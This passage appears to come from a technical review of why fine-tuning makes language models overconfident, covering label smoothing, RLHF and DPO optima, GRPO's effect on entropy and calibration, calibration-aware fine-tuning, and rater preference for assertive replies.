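The strongest version of the view therefore combines single-answer targets with a model that can fit each example individually. Such fitting is more likely in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note more generally, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that even a loss based on a proper scoring rule can produce poor calibration in practice, because the model may overfit or be unable to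 represent the true probabilities.

### The same effect in image classifiers

Researchers observed this pattern in image classifiers several years before they studied it in language models. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, an old 5-layer network, had an ECE of 0.049. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165 because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

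Guo and colleagues tracked a similar 110-layer network during training. Late in training, its loss on test images began to rise while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Its estimates of how likely it was to be right were getting worse even as it chose the right category more often. They explain that once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

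Calibration also got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when the researchers used less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Increasing the penalty kept improving calibration well past the point of highest accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation, but all three findings would be expected if a network becomes overconfident by fitting its examples too closely.

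Mukhoti and colleagues found that as they trained a 50-layer network, its probabilities became more concentrated both for the test images it got right and for those it got wrong. Late in training, the test loss rose only because of the images it got wrong.

They then weakened the push by using focal loss, which multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. This factor is small when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. With $\gamma = 2$, the push is about as strong as usual when that probability is 0.25, but only about 3% as strong at 0.9. Networks trained this way had smaller weights by the end of training and were better calibrated. Stopping ordinary training early worked less well, because networks had a noticeably higher error rate at the point where they were best calibrated.

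A single temperature also corrected most of the distortion, lowering the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A higher temperature similarly improved the calibration of the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. One would expect this if training had enlarged all the scores by a similar factor, because enlarging the scores has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

### Training on what the model already knows

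An image classifier usually starts from random weights, whereas a language model can already answer many of the questions in its fine-tuning data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prior knowledge matters. They sampled a model's answers to each training question several times and labelled the question known or unknown depending on whether the model got it right. They then built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. The sets ranged from entirely unknown questions to entirely known ones.

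The more known questions the training set contained, the worse the model's calibration became, and replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen it. With only known questions, accuracy on the test set levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, and average confidence ended above 85% on both right and wrong answers. With only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77. The calibration result held for three other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

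This fits the gradient argument well. When the model already gives the right answer the highest probability, a training update toward that answer can only increase its confidence, but when a wrong answer has the highest probability, the same update first lowers the probability of that wrong answer.

The finding that known questions cause more overconfidence doesn't fit the memorisation argument as well. A model can learn an isolated new fact only by memorising it, so one might expect unknown questions to cause more overconfidence. The balance in the yes-or-no example suggests another explanation. In a set of known questions, the model's top answer is always right, so even a model that generalises perfectly should learn to give that answer nearly 100% confidence. That confidence is too high for the test, which also includes questions the model can't answer. Part of the effect may therefore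 come from how Wang and colleagues selected the questions.

Wang and colleagues' results with ordinary training sets are harder to explain this way, because those sets mix known and unknown questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on five multiple-choice datasets, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of between 74% and 96% of its error rate. A model that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so Llama must have been close to certain of most of its answers. One of the datasets had only 580 training questions, few enough for a model of that size to memorise. However, the team started from instruction-tuned models, which were probably overconfident already.

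Removing known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

### When confidence rises but the ranking does not get worse

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks how token probabilities change during fine-tuning on longer answers. It covers six models, from the small BART to Qwen 2.5 14B, and three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD), and school mathematics (GSM8K). After each pass through the training data, it compares each test output's average token probability and quality with those from the previous pass.

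Token probability rose in 51% to 68% of these comparisons, depending on the model and task. On SQuAD and GSM8K, most of the increases came without any improvement in quality. In the extreme case of BART on GSM8K, token probability rose in 63% of comparisons, but both token probability and quality rose in fewer than 2%. On translation, most of the increases came with better quality in five of the six models.

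In one example, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70.

The study also reports that fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, and better in the other 104. "Calibration" here refers to the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how average quality changes as one discards the least confident outputs first. A score of 1 means that confidence ranks the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Because the ratio measures discrimination rather than the confidence gap, these mixed results can coexist with the steady rise in token probability.

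Like AUROC, the ratio doesn't change if confidence rises but the outputs stay in the same order, however overconfident the model becomes. It gets worse only when confidence rises so much more for poor outputs than for good ones that some poor outputs move above good ones in the ranking. The even split therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning leaves overconfidence unchanged on average.

The split may also partly result from how the study scored its measures. Some of the 12 confidence scores, such as entropy, are high when the model is unsure. Token probability and entropy carry nearly the same information, so their ratios should move in the same direction once high entropy counts as low confidence. But for BART on SQuAD, the ratio rose by 0.626 for token probability and fell by 0.638 for token entropy, and most other combinations of model and task show a similar pattern. If the study did not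 reverse the entropy scores, improvements and declines would roughly cancel out whatever fine-tuning does. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also gives some evidence that token probability reflects familiarity. On SQuAD and GSM8K, test examples that resembled the training data tended to get higher confidence, although the association was small. One clear exception to the upward trend was Flan-T5, another small model. When it learned to translate, 80% of its outputs improved in quality but fell in token probability.

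### Label smoothing as a test

If sharp targets cause overconfidence, then softening them should reduce it. Szegedy and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this, called label smoothing, which takes a small share ε of the target's probability and spreads it evenly over all K possible answers:

$$q'_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The derivative becomes $p_k - q'_k$, so training stops raising the right answer's probability before it reaches 1.

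In the yes-or-no example, smoothing with ε = 0.1 makes a model that memorises every question stop at 0.95 instead of approaching 1, while a model that generalises settles at 0.59 instead of 0.60. Smoothing has little effect on a model that has learned the right probability, so a large improvement suggests that the model was fitting its examples too closely. Smoothing seems to limit scores in this way in image classifiers. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the gap between the highest score and the average of the rest clustered around the value the formula predicts, with fewer extreme values.

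Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied the test to language models. They fine-tuned three models on three general instruction datasets, both with ordinary targets and with label smoothing at ε = 0.1, and measured token probabilities on MMLU.

| ECE on MMLU, ordinary → smoothed targets | Alpaca | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
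| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. This is the best evidence for the view in language models, because the two versions of each model differed only in their targets. With ordinary targets, however, Llama's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes, although both datasets have one-answer targets.

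The limit on the target token's probability doesn't fully explain why smoothing lowered Gemma's ECE from 0.341 to 0.020. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so with ε = 0.1 the target token gets a probability of 0.9 and every other token gets about 0.0000004. A multiple-choice test compares only the answer options, so a model that matched these targets exactly could still give its chosen option more than 99.99%. Smoothing probably works by keeping the model's scores smaller in general.

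It also helped much less in the versions of Llama 3 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary has difficulty concentrating its probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence to correct. They also suggest that fine-tuning can cause miscalibration by making a model's internal representations of different inputs less diverse. A mathematical result links lower diversity to a weaker guarantee on calibration, but they did not measure whether diversity fell in their models.

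Wang and colleagues used smoothing more selectively. Their method, CogCalib, checks the loss on each example during training. If the loss is below a threshold, the method treats the example as known and adds a penalty for overconfidence, which can be label smoothing or one of two alternatives. Other examples keep their ordinary targets. The threshold changes as the model learns. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with label smoothing as the penalty.

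| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ordinary with temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

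Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to the unknown examples, where the model needs the full training signal to learn the new answer. CogCalib helped less on unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers trained on OpenBookQA and tested on psychology questions from MMLU, the ECE fell only from 0.234 to 0.148.

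### Languages absent from the tuning data

Fine-tuning in a few languages can also make a model overconfident in others. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on datasets dominated by widely used languages, then tested them on translated versions of MMLU. The table shows average results on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, after tuning on OpenHermes.

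| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |

In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing the targets in the tuning data reduced the overconfidence in Yoruba too.

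Memorised answers can't directly explain this, since the models had no Yoruba questions to memorise. A general increase in the size of the scores could explain it, because that would sharpen the model's probabilities on any input. The result suggests that overconfidence spreads well beyond individual training examples, even if it begins with fitting them.

The pattern was weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Gemma's ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.171 after tuning on OpenHermes, but Mistral's fell from 0.150 to 0.132. Llama's rose slightly, from 0.143 to 0.159, even though its probabilities became more spread out (entropy rose from 0.391 to 0.435). So fine-tuning on single answers doesn't always sharpen a model's probabilities, and calibration can get worse even without sharpening.

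### What label sharpness leaves unexplained

Training on single correct answers explains rising token probabilities well, especially in multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't predict how large the rise will be. That seems to depend on the model's size, what it already knows and how often it sees each example. The view also applies most directly to SFT, while the only badly miscalibrated checkpoint in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* came after preference tuning, a later stage of training.

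Stated confidence is the hardest thing for this view to explain. Training a model to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France raises the probability of "Paris", but it doesn't show the model what to write when someone asks how sure it is. Ordinary instruction data also contains few answers with a percentage attached. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still know little about whether such stated numbers measure a model's confidence at all.

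If fine-tuning sharpened a model's token probabilities and the model based its stated confidence on them, that confidence could rise. But in the comparison by Proskurina and colleagues, stated confidence and token probabilities did not rise together.

Fine-tuning could also directly sharpen the probabilities of the confidence numbers a model writes. Suppose a base model writes "90%" with a probability of 0.40, "50%" with 0.35 and "10%" with 0.25, for an average of 56%. Sharpening these probabilities with a temperature of 0.5 raises the average to 61%, and at a temperature near zero the model almost always writes "90%". If "50%" had been the most likely number, the same process would have ended at 50%, so sharpening raises stated confidence only when the most likely number is high. In the same comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from just under 50% to just over 90%. Whether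 sharpening alone could produce that jump depends on how often the base model wrote each number, because an average near 50% could come from mostly middling numbers or from a mixture of very high and very low ones.

A model can also learn to sound certain from example answers, because most of them don't hedge. This effect would come from the way people or other models wrote the answers, possibly with more knowledge than the model being trained has. Softening the targets would not remove the effect.

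## The view that optimising for reward concentrates the model on one answer

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model calibrated if the model generalises instead of memorising its examples. Reinforcement learning does not preserve calibration in this way, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward, however small its lead over the alternatives. On this view, fine-tuned models are overconfident because concentrating on one answer is the best solution to the training problem, and more thorough training brings them closer to that solution.

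### The optimum with and without a penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) considers a question with two possible answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% the second. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward. If the only objective is to maximise expected reward, the optimal language model gives the first answer every time.

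RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting model, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\pi$ the new ones. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has

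$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to make the total 1.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the first answer's weight becomes 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and the second's stays at 0.4, so the first answer's new probability is 4.43/4.83, or about 92%. With β = 0.1, the first answer's weight is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability exceeds 99.99%.

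*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior. On that reading, with β = 0.1, one unit of reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1 in favour of an answer. Developers choose β to get good behaviour without moving the model too far from its starting point, so there is no reason to think that evidence of that strength is justified.

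The penalty limits how far the probabilities move, but it doesn't steer them towards calibrated values. It also carries over any imbalance in the starting model. Suppose the rewards match a 70/30 split in people's preferences and β is 1. If the starting model splits 50/50, the tuned model splits 70/30. If the starting model favours the first answer 80/20, the tuned model gives it 90%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", an answer that starts with almost no probability keeps almost none, even if many people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B compared two of its own answers, it often gave one nearly all the probability, possibly because the answers differed in length.

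They proposed replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimal model matches the reward model's preferences. A practical version reduced the divergence between the preferences of a tuned Llama-2-7B and those of the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57.

### A reward for being right

The argument is strongest when the reward simply marks answers right or wrong. Consider again the 100 yes-or-no questions that a model can't tell apart, 60 of which have the answer "yes". If the model answers "yes" with probability $p$, the expected number of right answers is

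$$60p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 20p$$

If the model answers "yes" with probability $p = 0.6$, it gets 52 of the 100 questions right. The best policy is to answer "yes" every time ($p = 1$), which gets 60 right. Repeated samples then agree 100% of the time while accuracy is 60%, a confidence gap of +40 points.

If "yes" earns an average reward of 0.6 and "no" earns 0.4, the expected reward is a straight line in $p$, the probability that the model answers "yes", so it is highest at $p = 1$. Cross-entropy training on the same questions would settle at 60%, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to the reward would not prevent the overconfidence, since a model that starts at 60% would still end at 92%.

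Unlike the argument from label sharpness, this one doesn't require memorisation. It also explains why developers might not notice a problem, since the concentrated model is more accurate than the calibrated one when each answers once. Always giving the most likely answer is sensible, but it is a mistake to read the resulting probability, or the agreement between samples, as the chance that the answer is right.

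### How GRPO sharpens the distribution

GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of ten answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on training.

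Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average push on the score of "yes" is $p(1-p)$ upwards for each "yes" question and the same amount downwards for each "no" question. Over the 100 yes-or-no questions, the total is $20p(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. In supervised training the total is $60 - 100p$, which changes sign at 0.6 and so keeps the model near that value. With the division, GRPO's total push becomes about $20\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.99$ this is about ten times as strong as without the division, so the model approaches certainty faster.

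The division can also change what the model converges to. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that disturbing a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms did about as well as GRPO without the division. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case.

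Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model's guesses cluster around 70%. When the event happens, slightly higher guesses earn slightly more reward. When it doesn't, they lose much more, because the logarithm is steeper on that side. The rare large losses exactly balance the frequent small gains. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and the guesses climb. In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, GRPO settled on the highest available number for every category of event with a probability above 50%, and on the lowest for every category below it.

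*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that GRPO raised confidence when the reward was for correctness alone. Qwen3-8B's average predicted confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but the study's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### How DPO sharpens the distribution

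For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO's loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The square bracket measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers. A larger shift always lowers the loss on that pair, so a model that memorises each judgment has no reason to stop, just as with a one-answer target.

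Even a model that generalises perfectly can become far too certain. Suppose judges choose answer A over B 60% of the time, and the starting model is evenly divided. DPO's average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which requires β times the bracket to be 0.405. With β = 0.1, the bracket is 4.05, and the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 58. The tuned model then gives A a probability of 98%, although only 60% of judges preferred it. RLHF has the same optimum, because DPO is derived from the formula for that optimum.

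The change is easier to see in shorter answers. If the answer is a single letter, the whole factor of 58 applies to one token. In a 100-token answer, an average change of 4% in each token's contribution to the odds produces the same factor. The model could therefore become nearly certain which of two long answers to give while its average token probability hardly changed.

### Entropy during reasoning training

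These formulas describe where training would end, but real training stops earlier. The best evidence on how far it gets comes from experiments with RLVR. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. They tracked the average entropy of the models' next-token probabilities.

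Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Performance $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than $b - a$. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted performance over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point on average. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve.

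Cui and colleagues also derived how a single update changes entropy. For a simplified model, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ an answer and $A(a)$ its advantage, the change is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the likelier answers earn more reward. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the likelier one is right, entropy falls immediately. If the other one is right, entropy rises as the probabilities approach 50/50, then falls once the right answer becomes the likelier one. In the experiments, the covariance between an answer's likelihood and its reward stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easy questions. So the better a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, the faster its entropy falls.

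*UloRL* (2025) traces the loss of entropy to tokens in right answers that the model already gives a very high probability. When the researchers excluded these tokens from training, entropy rose instead of falling in the three models they tried. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' finding that, in supervised fine-tuning, known questions raise confidence most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, adds that a model with lower entropy tries fewer new approaches, so it finds fewer new successes and reinforces an ever narrower set of answers, which lowers entropy further.

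### Whether the loss of entropy is unavoidable

When Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty, entropy stabilised but performance got worse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but makes the model less accurate on its training problems. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out.

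Another simple remedy is a direct bonus for entropy, but it is sensitive to the weight chosen. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the bonus had little effect at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, and made entropy explode at 0.01. Sampling at a higher temperature during training delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to earlier work described in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

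More selective methods worked better. A few tokens account for most of the covariance. In one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues penalised only high-covariance tokens. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary GRPO, and the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The curve linking performance to entropy therefore describes runs without such measures, and Cui and colleagues did not claim it was universal.

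Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a clearer counterexample in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising, and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that entropy is also affected by GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 was enough to prevent the collapse.

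However, keeping entropy high does not guarantee a better model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several variants of GRPO and found that those with higher entropy did not consistently score better on benchmarks. One variant lost nearly all its entropy early and still solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Another, designed to preserve entropy, fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

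### From low entropy to overconfidence

Entropy per token differs from confidence in an answer. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and always reach the same answer, or write predictable text that ends in a different answer each time. So falling entropy shows overconfidence only if confidence also moves away from accuracy.

Jin and colleagues tested the connection by changing the weight on entropy during GRPO. They compared runs with weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative weight speeds up the collapse. For each run, they recorded the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO raised both and narrowed the difference between them. These effects weakened as the weight increased from −0.001 to 0.002.

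Part of this result follows almost automatically from the definition of entropy, since a run with lower entropy will produce answers with higher log-probabilities. The narrower difference between right and wrong answers is more informative, because it means token probability distinguishes them less well. But the study covers only one model and did not measure ECE.

### Preference collapse in multiple-choice answers

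Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, extend the argument to preference tuning. They define preference collapse more broadly than the 2024 paper did, as a tuned model favouring the preferred answer in a pair by more than people do. They propose that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

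They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and the medical exam dataset MedMCQA. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the probability given to the chosen letter ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. They describe Vicuna 7B as trained with RLHF and the other three as trained with DPO.

The results are consistent with preference collapse, but they don't isolate it as the cause of poor calibration. Xiao and colleagues chose models with poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B assistant because its calibration was decent. They didn't vary the amount of preference collapse to see whether ECE changed with it. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, Vicuna 7B v1.5 had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, so its overconfidence can't come from optimising for reward in that stage.

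Vicuna may still be a useful comparison. Its ECE was 25% of its error rate (for a model that was always certain, it would be 100%), compared with 41% to 55% for the DPO models. One would expect this gap if preference tuning adds to the concentration, but the models also differ in their base versions and training data.

### When calibration and accuracy conflict

Xiao and colleagues then ask whether such models can become calibrated without losing accuracy. A model that guesses at random can be perfectly calibrated, so they target the most accurate model with an ECE of zero and use its accuracy as a threshold.

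Below the threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, a model can in principle reach an ECE of zero and keep its accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some error must remain. They also bound the error by the distance from the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can have probabilities that differ from the target model's by a total of at most 0.2 per question on average. Its class-wise ECE, which scores all four options, can't exceed that difference.

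The second regime exists by definition, because any model more accurate than the most accurate calibrated one must have some calibration error. How much this matters depends on where the threshold lies, which Xiao and colleagues leave as an open question. It may be high, because a model that is right 80% of the time could assign 80% confidence to every answer it chooses and so have no confidence gap. Temperature scaling can often bring a model close to that without changing any of its answers.

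### The repair and its results

Xiao and colleagues repair models in the calibratable regime with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss applied only to the answer letter. A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions. This raises accuracy further but, by their account, moves the model into the non-calibratable regime, so RCFT adds a penalty for miscalibration. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy, and repeats. The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources.

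| Model | ECE, before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

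CFT lowered the ECE of all four models and slightly improved their accuracy. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the models' replies to general requests after CFT were about as good as before, winning 46% to 62% of the time. CFT also lowered the ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, from a range of 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069.

CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less consistent. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better than CFT for Llama and Vicuna. Temperature scaling also had better class-wise ECE for all four models on the original three sources. As with the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, much of the damage seems to have been uniform sharpening.

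RCFT's gains were narrower than they appear in the table. Its large accuracy lead over CFT disappeared on ARC-Challenge, where the two were within about 1.5 points for every model. The calibration penalty also contributed little. Llama did slightly better without it, reaching 89.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.088, and Olmo and Mistral had about the same ECE either way. The penalty substantially lowered ECE only for Vicuna, from 0.122 to 0.047, but Vicuna's accuracy also dropped from 83% to 60%. Models trained on the penalty alone had almost no calibration error and accuracy close to 25%, so they had learned to guess.

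CFT's success counts against the claim that almost any fine-tuning raises confidence, and against the simplest form of the argument from label sharpness, because CFT trains on single correct answers and still reduced overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues report that it greatly lowered confidence in wrong answers and slightly raised it in right ones. Cross-entropy would have this effect on an overconfident model because the model's confident mistakes dominate the loss. Further training could still bring the overconfidence back through memorisation.

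### The gap between concentrated answers and stated confidence

All of this concerns the probabilities a model gives to its answers, but a reward for correctness doesn't score the confidence the model states. Suppose that after answering a mathematics problem, a model adds "90% sure" in 70% of its responses and "60% sure" in the other 30%. The reward depends only on the answer, so both versions have the same advantage. The average update to "90%" is then proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. Chance will still change how often the model states each number during training, but the reward doesn't favour high ones.

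Concentration could still affect stated confidence indirectly. It could make the model choose from a narrower range of confidence numbers, as supervised fine-tuning might. A model might also base its stated confidence on its reasoning, which contains fewer signs of doubt once every attempt reaches the same conclusion. And if the model states its confidence before it answers, training can reinforce the numbers that tend to come before right answers.

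*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after GRPO, models' stated confidence in mathematics and programming clusters on a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers. But instruction-tuned models already tend to state near-maximum confidence, so the clustering may have started before GRPO. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that stated confidence can be concentrated before reinforcement learning begins, and that this hinders later training that rewards good calibration. The experiment by Bereket and Leskovec shows that GRPO can drive stated confidence to extremes, but only when the reward scores the stated numbers.

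None of the other experiments measured stated confidence. Cui and colleagues measured entropy, Jin and colleagues measured the log-probability of tokens, and Xiao and colleagues measured the probability of answer letters. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward for correctness, hold entropy at its starting level in one, and ask both for their confidence in the same answers. If stated confidence rose equally in both, something other than concentration would have to explain the rise. Preference tuning could more easily raise stated confidence directly, because the judge sees the whole reply and can favour confident wording.

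## The view that people and tests reward sounding certain

On this view, fine-tuned models sound confident because the people who compare their replies prefer the ones that sound sure. A reward model trained on these choices gives such replies higher scores, and the language model learns to write them. However, the reward model might not learn the raters' preference, or training might not pass the reward model's bias on to the language model. A related argument is based on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for admitting doubt.

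### What raters choose

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated replies that varied in assertiveness and asked people to judge them. Raters preferred the more assertive replies. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which replies had errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests some reasons. Raters short of time may rely on superficial features, and a rater who is unsure but has to choose still produces a definite judgment.

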